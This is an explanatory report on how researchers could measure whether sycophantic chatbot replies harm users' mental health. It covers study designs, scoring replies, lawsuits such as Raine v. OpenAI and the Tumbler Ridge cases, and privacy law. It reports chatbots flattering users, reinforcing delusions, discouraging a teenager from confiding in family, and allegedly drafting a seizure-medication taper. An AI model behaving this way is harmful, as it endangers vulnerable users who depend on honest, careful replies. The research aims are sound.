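The full update lasted only about three days, which makes any effect on users' health hard to detect. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If researchers could link 50 million of them to death records, about 58 would die by suicide in any three days at the American rate, and the study could reliably detect only a rise of around 40% or more. Researchers could count deaths over the following month in case the harm was delayed, but this would add hundreds of deaths unrelated to the update. Nadia became ill over six months, so three days of extra flattery may be too little to cause harm.

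OpenAI may have better data from an A/B test it ran before the launch, in which some users got the new version and others kept the old one. If OpenAI assigned users at random and kept a record of who was in each group, researchers could compare the two groups' later health with very little risk of confounding. OpenAI says the number of users was small, so the test could hardly answer questions about suicide, but it might be large enough to show differences in questionnaire answers or hospital admissions.

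Tests like this also make the date of a change less clear. When a petition website introduced an AI writing tool, about six months passed between the first tests and the full launch, so *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used the start of testing as the date of the change in one of its analyses.

When an update reaches everyone at once, researchers can look for a comparison group on another service. After a Chinese mental-health forum introduced an AI agent, *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (2026) compared the forum's counsellors with matched counsellors on a large forum that had no AI. This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose admissions rise from 50 to 60 per 100,000 among ChatGPT users after an update, and from 40 to 45 among Claude users. The estimated effect is 10 − 5, or 5 per 100,000.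 The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the update, and it fails if unhappy users switch to Claude because of the update.

Without a comparison group, researchers can use an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and checks whether the level or slope changes at a given date. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used this method to track the mood and topics of posts in a forum of people with AI partners around the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Anything else that changes around the same date can distort the result. Simply comparing counts before and after the date is weaker still, which is one reason to be careful with the finding in *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* that most cases came after GPT-4o's release.

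OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Researchers could therefore follow people for longer than after the April update, but the results would be harder to interpret. OpenAI had already removed the model once and restored it after paying users complained. By the second removal, only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI (2026). These users were presumably unusually attached to it. Even if there were 800,000 of them, only about eight would be expected to die by suicide before 11 March. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that OpenAI also removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on that date. Some people may also have kept using GPT-4o through other software, because OpenAI still offered it to developers.

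Losing the model might itself also hurt people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research on users of the companion app Replika, who expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a beloved pet. A rise in distress after GPT-4o disappeared could therefore mean that users missed it rather than that its replies had been good for them. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's users about two weeks' notice, which may have reduced their grief. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their feelings of loss. Researchers could partly separate grief from the effects of the replies by measuring health several months later, if no other model change happened in the meantime.

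### Turning replies into an exposure score

All these designs, except studies of model changes, need a score for how sycophantic each user's chatbot was. The obvious method is to have a language model rate every reply, then average each user's ratings over a fixed period before the outcome.

The ratings should come from the replies the user actually received. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that sycophancy depends on how people access a model, so sending the user's old messages to the same model again could produce replies that are more or less flattering than the originals.

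*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) includes a scale that would suit Nadia's case. An AI judge rates a conversation's sycophancy from 1 (a pass) to 4 (a failure that is central to a reply or persists over several turns), and separately scores how well the chatbot acknowledges the user's feelings. In one example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The chatbot passes if it recognises the team lead's frustration, but fails if it calls the delay deliberate without evidence. If the team lead later produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the chatbot should change its view and agree, which no longer counts as sycophancy.

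Researchers would have to adapt this scale to single replies. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* is an alternative, with eight statements that a person or model rates from 1 to 5. But two of the statements concern the chatbot's enthusiasm, and people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to find it more empathetic. For a study of delusions, the three statements about uncritical agreement are probably a better measure than the total score. The team's three AI raters each scored each conversation only once, so a health study should first check whether a model gives the same reply the same score twice.

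If Nadia receives n replies with scores s₁ to sₙ, her exposure is

E = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n.

Suppose she receives 600 replies, of which 420 score 1 and 60 each score 2, 3 and 4. Her average is 1.6, which looks mild, although 60 replies had the worst possible score. A single night with 200 replies would also count as much as several ordinary weeks. Researchers could average the scores for each day first and report the share of 4s separately.

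An average also ignores the order of the replies. Morrin and colleagues argue that risk often builds over a long series of exchanges, and recommend tracking when a chatbot first validates a belief and how the user's certainty then changes. A chatbot whose score rises steadily from 1 to 4 over three months may be much more dangerous than one that stays at 2.5, although both have the same average.

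The choice of period matters at least as much. If researchers averaged the 90 days before Nadia's September admission, they would start in June, after she had come to believe in the plot, so they would be measuring how the chatbot treated someone who was already ill. Leaving out the last two weeks before admission, a common precaution, wouldn't solve this in her case. Scoring the replies from before her first recorded symptom would be better, but dating that symptom requires regular questionnaires or a careful clinical history.

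### What rating errors do to the result

Random errors in the ratings make a real association look weaker. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns about this for AI-generated labels in general. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the exposure × reliability of the outcome),

where reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that is real and not random error.

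In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three people judged whether 48 exchanges were sycophantic, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.67. Agreement isn't quite the same thing as reliability, but 0.67 is a reasonable value for an example. Suppose that the true correlation between sycophancy and later depression is 0.20, and that the depression score has a reliability of 0.85. Researchers would observe

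0.20 × √(0.67 × 0.85) = 0.15.

A study needs about 194 people to detect a correlation of 0.20 with 80% power. If measurement errors lower the correlation to 0.15, it needs about 340, roughly three-quarters more. Averaging many replies would make the measure more reliable and reduce the number of extra people needed.

Consistent errors are more dangerous because they can push the result either way. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated a drug trial in which annotators labeled side effects, with the true effect set at 1.0. An annotator who made random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two others were more accurate overall but missed side effects mainly in one group, and their estimates were 0.37 and 1.43. These errors were in the outcome, but a chatbot study would have the same problem if the AI rater were stricter about replies to people who later fell ill.

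Human ratings of a random sample can correct for this. Researchers compare them with the AI's scores to estimate how the AI errs, then adjust the result for the whole study. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes several such methods and finds that it also helps to keep the AI's probability for each label, such as a 55% chance that a reply is sycophantic, instead of only its top choice. The correction is only as good as the human ratings, and psychiatrists disagree widely about some kinds of replies.

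### Fixing the score before anyone sees the outcomes

Researchers can score sycophancy in many defensible ways. They can count flattery or only agreement with false beliefs, and average the score over 30 days or 180. If they try 20 unrelated definitions on data with no real effect, the chance that at least one gives a statistically significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real definitions overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still far above 5%. This can happen without cheating, because a researcher who expects harm may honestly conclude that the definition that links sycophancy to harm is the most sensible one.

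Such expectations can be wrong. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made choices about matters such as investments and charitable giving, some after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Of 249 experts asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected its advice to push people with opposite leanings further apart. Instead, the choices of people with opposite leanings moved closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. This result is a good reason for a health study to test for benefit as well as harm, and to commit to its methods beforehand. It doesn't show that a flattering chatbot is safe for Nadia, because these were economic decisions by people who weren't in crisis.

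Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before the analysis. Conlon and Schwardmann did this for their experiment. For a linked study, the plan should specify the rating instructions, the exact version of the AI rater, the averaging period, the main outcome, the comparison group and the factors to adjust for. Researchers can still try other definitions, but readers will know which definition they chose in advance.

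When a study uses existing records, a published plan isn't enough, because researchers might have looked at the data before writing the plan. A separate custodian, such as a hospital's data office, should therefore hold the outcomes. The scoring team would receive the logs under study numbers, rate every reply and send the scores to the custodian. The custodian would release the outcomes only after receiving the scores, and only for the analysis the team had registered.

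The logs can reveal the outcome. If Nadia writes in October about her time on the ward, a rater will know what happened and may judge the chatbot's earlier replies more harshly. The custodian should end each case's log before the admission and end the controls' logs on the same date. Human raters also shouldn't know which model wrote a reply, since GPT-4o's reputation could affect their scores. The annotators in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* saw the user's message, the reply and the scoring instructions, but not the model's name or how the user had reached it.

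Researchers who don't yet know which definition to choose can explore half the data, then test their choice on the other half, whose outcomes the custodian has held back. Only the second half counts towards the sample size. To detect a doubled risk of suicide with 1% of users exposed, a study would therefore need to follow about 22 million people instead of 11 million.

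## Conversation records disclosed in wrongful-death lawsuits

A lawsuit can link a chatbot user's conversations to a health outcome, but only for one person at a time, and a linked study needs many people. The plaintiff's lawyers would quote the user's chat log, and the provider would ask for the user's hospital file to argue that the user was already ill. The case file would hold both records, perhaps along with the company's internal messages about the account. Outsiders would see only the parts that became public.

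### How a private chat becomes public

After a death, a relative who can unlock the person's phone or computer usually finds the chats. The family's lawyers then write a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, and quote the passages that best support their case. Complaints are normally public, so these excerpts are usually the first thing journalists and researchers see.

If the case survives the company's early attempts to have it dismissed, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a process called discovery. The family can ask for the company's own copy of the log, which may include details that an export leaves out, such as safety classifiers' scores. The company can ask for medical and school records. A protective order typically restricts this evidence to the lawyers, their experts and the court, who may use it only for the lawsuit.

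The public can also see evidence when one side attaches it to a court filing, because American courts presume that anyone may read what the parties file. A party that wants to keep a filing secret has to ask the judge to seal it. A trial would reveal much more, but most civil cases settle first, and evidence that isn't public by then usually stays private.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, and her complaint quoted some of the chats. The company argued, among other things, that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed.

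Garcia told a Senate committee in September 2025 that, even after suing, she had not been allowed to read her son's last messages because the company called them confidential trade secrets.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury will hear her case, so the public record of Sewell's conversations consists largely of what her lawyers chose to quote. Character.AI has since gone bankrupt, so it is uncertain what will happen to its own copies of minors' chats.

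### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents looked through his phone after he died in April 2025 and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI on 26 August, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, they accuse the company of negligence and of selling a defectively designed product.

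In their complaint, the plaintiffs count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They also say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The plaintiffs allege that the systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them (Fortune, 2025).

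The six-to-one ratio of ChatGPT's mentions of suicide to Adam's is less informative than it sounds because chatbots usually write much longer messages than their users do. If ChatGPT wrote six times as many words as Adam, which is quite plausible, it mentioned suicide no more often per word than he did. A reply that gives a suicide hotline number also counts as a mention. Researchers would learn more from the share of replies that discouraged him from getting help. The Center for Humane Technology notes that the filings describe ChatGPT discouraging Adam from talking to his family, but these examples don't show how common such replies were.

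The flags are better evidence because OpenAI's systems produced them before the outcome was known. If the complaint's counts are right, the company had a signal that strengthened over several months. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other users had a similar rise in flags and lived, so it isn't clear how well the signal predicts a death.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). In a public statement at the time, the company said the complaint quoted selected portions of his chats that needed more context, and that the company had given the transcripts to the court under seal. It also argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

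Both sides' descriptions of the log could be accurate. If each of 100 referrals mentioned suicide once, ChatGPT would still have mentioned it about 5.5 times as often as Adam in its other replies. A chatbot can also recommend a crisis line in one conversation and discourage someone from confiding in his mother in another. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts matter more to the question of cause, because they would mean that he was already at risk when the conversations began, though ChatGPT could still have made things worse. Someone with the whole log could check whether ChatGPT's replies changed before Adam's condition did, but while the transcripts remain under seal, outsiders have only the two sides' excerpts.

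At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raines' suit with 12 others against OpenAI so that one court could handle shared discovery and legal questions (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026)). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

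The parties dispute whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect it from the stricter rules of product liability. If the court disagrees, the families can argue that ChatGPT's design was defective, and OpenAI's design decisions and safety tests would become central evidence.

### When the family doesn't have the log

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, as Fortune (2025) reported. Her family could see some of his conversations because he had posted hours of videos in which he scrolled through them. The estate says OpenAI refused to hand over the full history.

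The videos are a poor substitute for a log because Soelberg chose what to film, and presumably favoured replies that supported his beliefs. If ChatGPT sometimes told him to see a doctor, he had little reason to show it. The published chats also don't cover the final days before the killing, when ChatGPT's replies might matter most.

OpenAI's positions in the two cases are hard to reconcile. It told the Raines that excerpts are misleading without the full log, but Adams's estate says the estate can't get the full log. The difference may have a legal reason, since Adams never owned the account and her estate may have had no authority to consent on her son's behalf. Soelberg's estate brought a separate suit in federal court, and in April 2026 a judge refused to pause it while the state cases continue (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

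Even relatives who have the device may have to wait to see the conversations. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. Lebanese police investigated his devices, and his family say they had no information for three months. A researcher interviewing them soon after the death, while they remembered his last weeks clearly, would have had no conversations to ask about.

### The suits of 2026

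In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the California court that the number of suits could soon double from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Habib's family sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT steered their son towards dark philosophical ideas after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). That count also needs to be compared with other conversations about ancient ethics, because the words would come up often in any of them.

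Tech Justice Law, which represents the Habibs, filed two other suits the same week. In another case, a mother is suing over her daughter's suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that the daughter used ChatGPT that night.

One suit from October concerns a death that nobody has described as suicide. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. This claim should be much easier to test than one about despair, because the log would contain the schedule and its date, and prescriptions and blood tests might show whether she followed it.

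The largest group of new suits follows a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. Victims' families filed seven suits in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). The provincial government is also suing. These suits all concern one user's conversations, so a count of lawsuits greatly overstates the number of logs.

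The Tumbler Ridge complaints also make claims about OpenAI's internal decisions, which researchers rarely learn about any other way. Michigan Public (2026) reported that one complaint alleges an automated system flagged the account in June 2025 and the safety team urged management to notify the authorities. OpenAI closed the account instead, and Van Rootselaar opened another. The later suits allege that officials responsible for public relations overrode the safety team. OpenAI disputes the claims about its decision-making, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

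If the allegation about the safety team is right, a classifier and several employees had identified the danger eight months before the shooting. The case would then be mostly about how a company responds to a warning, which a study of sycophancy scores would not measure. Researchers who linked only the shooter's first account to her death, and not her second, would also wrongly think she had stopped using ChatGPT the previous summer.

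OpenAI wants the suits moved to Canada. It argues that much of the evidence about causes, including evidence from the shooter's mental-health providers, is in British Columbia, where a California court can't compel people to produce it (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). The argument serves OpenAI's interests, but if the cases stay in California, the court may indeed have a detailed conversation log and an incomplete medical history.

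### What the Stored Communications Act forbids

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, limits when a company may disclose its users' messages. Congress wrote it for electronic communication services, such as email providers, which carry messages between people, and remote computing services, which store or process data for customers. Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, a company that offers either service to the public must not knowingly disclose the contents of the communications it holds "to any person or entity". The rule for remote computing services applies only if the company holds the contents solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to access them for other purposes.

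One of the Act's exceptions is for consent. A provider may disclose a message if its sender or an addressee agrees, and a remote computing service may also disclose one if its subscriber agrees, according to an earlier edition of the U.S. Code (2010). Nadia wrote the prompts and received the replies, so her consent should cover the whole conversation. But the exception only provides that the company "may" disclose, so her consent would allow it to give researchers her log but wouldn't require it to.

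A dead user can't consent to the release of their chats. Massachusetts's highest court ruled in 2017 that the representatives of a man's estate could lawfully consent to Yahoo's release of his emails. Other courts might allow this for chats too, but a parent or child isn't automatically the estate's representative.

The Act is less strict about account records than about the contents of messages. It restricts a provider from giving account records to a government body, but not to private researchers. Under the Act, OpenAI could probably tell a private hospital when consenting patients had logged in, though other privacy laws would still apply. A hospital run by a state university might count as a government body. A sycophancy or suicide-risk score would be harder to classify, because contents include any information about a message's "substance, purport, or meaning". A score computed from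 the text seems to fit that definition even if the text never leaves the company.

### Whether the Act covers chatbots

Lawyers disagree about whether these 1986 rules apply to ChatGPT, since they were written without chatbots in mind. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that they do. She points out that courts have for more than 20 years treated data passing between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, although there is no human at the other end. Courts have also counted search queries and text typed into online forms as the contents of communications. On that view, both prompts and replies qualify.

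Her other evidence is a warrant citing the Act that Homeland Security investigators obtained for a ChatGPT user's data. She admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email. OpenAI's policy requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives the contents of chats to law enforcement, which is consistent with the Act but would also be sensible without it.

The main argument on the other side comes from a murder case in which the California Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they could access and use their customers' information for their own business purposes. The same reasoning would seem to exclude OpenAI, which uses many conversations to improve its models. EFF, a digital-rights group, and two other organisations asked the California Supreme Court to reject the ruling. They argued that people still expect their messages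 to stay private when a provider can read them.

Whether the Act applies matters most when the user hasn't agreed to disclosure. If it applies, a person suing over someone else's conversations generally can't use a civil subpoena to get them from the provider, because the Act's exceptions don't mention civil subpoenas. Otherwise, a judge can weigh the conversations' relevance against the user's privacy.

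Judges have ordered or refused disclosure in other disputes. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). A New York judge cancelled a subpoena for another user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research and preparation for a lawsuit (The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026)). Most conversations about health wouldn't be protected on those grounds.

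### The Tumbler Ridge ruling

On 3 December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, refused to seal the Tumbler Ridge chat logs. OpenAI and Altman had asked her to do so, citing the Stored Communications Act, British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Corley found no specific, compelling reasons to seal them that outweighed the public's interest in access. She called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already published many of the conversations.

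Corley ruled that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. This is narrower than ruling that the Act doesn't apply, so another company could make a fuller argument. Other judges also don't have to follow her ruling. She found the reference to British Columbia's privacy law too vague. Neither the police nor the province had asked for sealing, and the province opposed it.

Corley ordered the logs' release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The two sides have 14 days to propose a narrow way to seal those conversations. The plaintiffs had also wanted possible sexual content involving a minor removed, but Corley refused because ChatGPT's replies to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the case.

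If the release goes ahead, researchers will be able to check what the lawyers and journalists have reported against a much longer text. They could see how ChatGPT responded when the user first mentioned her mental health, and whether its replies changed on the second account. They would still need her medical history to know whether her health was getting worse at the time.

In the ruling, Corley noted that no person or body in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest during more than a month of argument. But the user was dead, and people she wrote about may not have known that their names were in the logs. A court has to decide mainly on the objections that someone raises, while a research ethics board would probably want somebody to look for those people's details before publication.

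### Twenty million chats in the copyright suits

The copyright suits against OpenAI have produced a different kind of evidence. The New York Times and other publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced or drew on their articles, so they needed to look at ordinary use rather than a few striking cases. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused their request to preserve all of ChatGPT's output logs. In *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (Wang, 2025), she recalled asking whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the data of users who had requested deletion. Months later, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted.

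That July the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying and other private information removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI later tried to hand over only the logs relevant to the publishers' claims. On 7 November Wang ordered it to hand over all 20 million, because logs without any of the publishers' material could also be relevant to OpenAI's fair-use defence.

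She relied on three safeguards: a sample far smaller than the tens of billions of stored logs, de-identification, and a protective order (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). She refused to reconsider in December (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that the scale of the disclosure was out of proportion to the needs of the case. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders. He distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phone calls had been wiretapped, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI (National Law Review).

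| | Wrongful-death suits | Copyright suits |
|---|---|---|
| Whose chats | People who came to harm | A random sample of consumer conversations |
| Number of logs | One person's history per case | 20 million conversations |
| Identity | Known | Removed |
| Later health | Known, often a death | Unknown |
| Who can read them | Parties and experts, plus the public for filed excerpts | Parties and experts under a protective order |

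OpenAI has described the 20 million conversations as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. If crises appeared in these conversations at the rates OpenAI later estimated for messages, about 10,000 would contain signs of suicidal thoughts or planning, and about 2,000 would contain signs of possible psychosis or mania. Researchers could use the sample to learn how ChatGPT usually answered people in distress, which they can't learn from the wrongful-death files. But the sample ends before most of Adam Raine's conversations and before the sycophantic update of April 2025. The protective order also restricts who can use the sample, and nobody could link a de-identified conversation to a later hospital admission.

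### Why the suits say little about risk

A complete log from a lawsuit can clearly show that a chatbot's safeguards failed in a particular conversation, whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, and whether the company's systems detected a problem. If a company claims that its chatbot always directs suicidal users to help, one authentic log of it failing to do so is enough to disprove the claim. An excerpt in a complaint is weaker evidence because the next reply might change its meaning.

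These lawsuits don't show how often chatbots cause harm. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If they died by suicide at the American rate, there would be around 112,000 such deaths among them each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. The true figure is probably lower, because many users live in countries with lower rates. Still, it would be easy to find dozens of people who discussed suicide with ChatGPT before they died, whether ChatGPT raised the risk of suicide, lowered it or had no effect. The small number of suits doesn't show that harm is rare either, since most families never see the chats or speak to a lawyer.

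Pooling the cases wouldn't fix this, because lawyers choose them partly by what the chatbot said. Suppose the chatbot encouraged a harmful belief in 30 of 100 users who died by suicide and in 30 of 100 similar users who lived, so encouragement made no difference. If lawyers accept 20 of the 30 suicide cases with encouragement and only one of the other 70, encouragement will appear in 20 of the 21 lawsuits.

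| | Chatbot encouraged the belief | Chatbot did not |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 users who died | 30 | 70 |
| The 21 whose families sue | 20 | 1 |
| 100 similar users who lived | 30 | 70 |

A researcher who compared the lawsuits with the survivors would find that the conversations contained encouragement in 95% of the lawsuits and 30% of the survivors' cases. The estimated odds ratio would be about 47, although the true value is 1. Adding more lawsuits would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

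The number of cases would be small even without this bias. If all 33 coordinated suits supplied a usable log and researchers found four suitable controls for each, a behaviour present in 30% of the controls would have to be present in about 57% of the cases for them to reliably detect the difference. A study of deaths would have fewer cases, because some of the suits concern people who are still alive.

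Researchers could still use a pool to see which sequences of replies recur, by applying the labels that the Stanford-led team developed for its 19 donated logs. They could also test warning systems on conversations from the period before each death, provided they ran the same systems on other people's logs to count false alarms. They would want full transcripts for both, because pooled complaints would mostly show which passages lawyers find persuasive.

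Protective orders are the main legal obstacle. Evidence that OpenAI produces for one lawsuit usually can't go into a research archive unless the judge changes the order or the parties agree. This is somewhat easier to negotiate when one court oversees many of the suits, as it does here. But a protective order generally covers what a family receives through discovery, not the copy it found on a phone. The Raines could probably donate their copy of Adam's conversations without OpenAI's permission, and whoever represents his estate could request his medical records. Families who settle would need to make sure that the agreement still allows such donations.

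To estimate risk, researchers would have to find deaths without relying on lawsuits, such as by asking the next of kin for conversation logs in every suicide that a coroner investigates in one region. Some of those families would have logs in which the chatbot responded well, which lawyers would have no reason to file.

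## Rules and institutions that could give independent researchers access

A researcher who has a coroner's list of suicides still needs someone to provide those people's chatbot conversations. As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or Britain entitles independent researchers to a person's chatbot log together with that person's later health records. The EU comes closest, because researchers may be able to demand some of OpenAI's data from January 2027. Elsewhere, researchers mostly depend on what users donate and what companies choose to share.

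### American health-privacy law

HIPAA, the main American health-privacy law, covers health insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and most doctors and hospitals. It also covers "business associates", the contractors that handle patients' records for these organizations. A chatbot company becomes a business associate when a hospital buys its software to work with those records. The hospital and the company must first sign an agreement to protect the records. Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* notes that the big AI companies typically don't offer such agreements with their consumer products.

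HIPAA doesn't apply when a user types symptoms into an ordinary ChatGPT account. It also doesn't apply to ChatGPT's health feature, according to MedCity News (2026). Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), warns that connecting medical records to the feature "would remove the HIPAA protection from those records" (EPIC, *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA*, 2026). Some state consumer protection laws may apply instead, such as Washington's My Health My Data Act (BCLP, *The HIPAA Trap*), but they don't give researchers a right to access the data.

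Under HIPAA, hospitals can release records for research with a patient's permission or a review board's waiver, and they need neither for patients who have died. The main obstacle to a linked study is getting the consumer chats, because HIPAA gives researchers no way to obtain them.

A hospital that offers its patients a chatbot under a HIPAA agreement would have both the transcripts and the health outcomes, so a study linking them would probably be the easiest to run in the United States. But patients may confide less in a hospital's chatbot than in a general-purpose one, and the hospital will presumably have set it up to give more cautious answers.

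### Health data in the European Union

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives extra protection to health information, which would include much of what Nadia writes. Researchers can use this information with a person's explicit consent, or without it if national or EU law permits the research and requires suitable safeguards. This is how Danish researchers can study whole registers without asking everyone in them.

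The GDPR also entitles each user to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. This right covers more than the export button provides. The copy should include any safety classifier score the company has attached to the account, although a company might resist by citing trade secrets. European volunteers could therefore donate more data than American ones, but each would have to request it and pass it on.

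The European Health Data Space, a regulation adopted in 2025, will make health records in the EU easier for researchers to get. National bodies will issue permits for research on hospital and registry data inside secure environments, mostly from March 2029. Patients will be able to opt out. The regulation also covers makers of wellness apps, but a general-purpose chatbot probably doesn't count as a wellness app, so researchers will still need another way to get the conversations.

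### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

Independent researchers may be able to get access through Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", its first such designation of an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). ChatGPT therefore falls under the Act's strictest rules, which apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

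Approved academics, whom the Act calls vetted researchers, can then request non-public data to study "systemic risks" to the EU. These include serious harm to mental well-being, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Researchers can't use Article 40 to get conversations from Claude or Character.AI because the Commission has not designated either service.

It isn't clear that researchers can get ordinary ChatGPT conversations either. The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies for designation because it can search the web (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that its 159.1 million European search users are only some of its users, and argue that the chat function could still count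 as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. But the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging. If OpenAI wins a similar distinction, researchers might get Nadia's searches about employment law but not the conversations about the plot.

If chats do count, the detailed rules are fairly favourable to a linked study. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists individual users' histories among the data that researchers can request. It also lists the results of A/B tests, so researchers could request the results of OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, if OpenAI kept the records and the test included Europeans. A company's commercial interests can justify tighter security but not an automatic refusal. The regulation provides for combining the data with other sources. It names public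 interest and research, rather than consent, as the legal grounds, so a study could include people who would never volunteer.

Researchers would still have to get the health records separately. They would also need names or other identifiers to match those records to the conversation logs, which the regulator might consider more data than the research requires.

There may also be a dispute about what "data" means. Neither the Act nor the regulation defines the word, and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this by reading it as ready-made, anonymous totals. Researchers cannot link such totals to a person's hospital admission. They also have to specify data they have never seen, a problem that *Seeing in the dark* describes for social media. Companies must publish catalogues of their data to help with this, but Katrin Weller of the German research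 institute GESIS said in a talk that the existing ones are superficial, according to Bruns's (2026) summary in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

Weller also said in mid-September 2026, almost eleven months after applications opened, that regulators had not yet approved any requests for non-public data. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this kind of access to study Google, but AlgorithmWatch says only that it has requested access.

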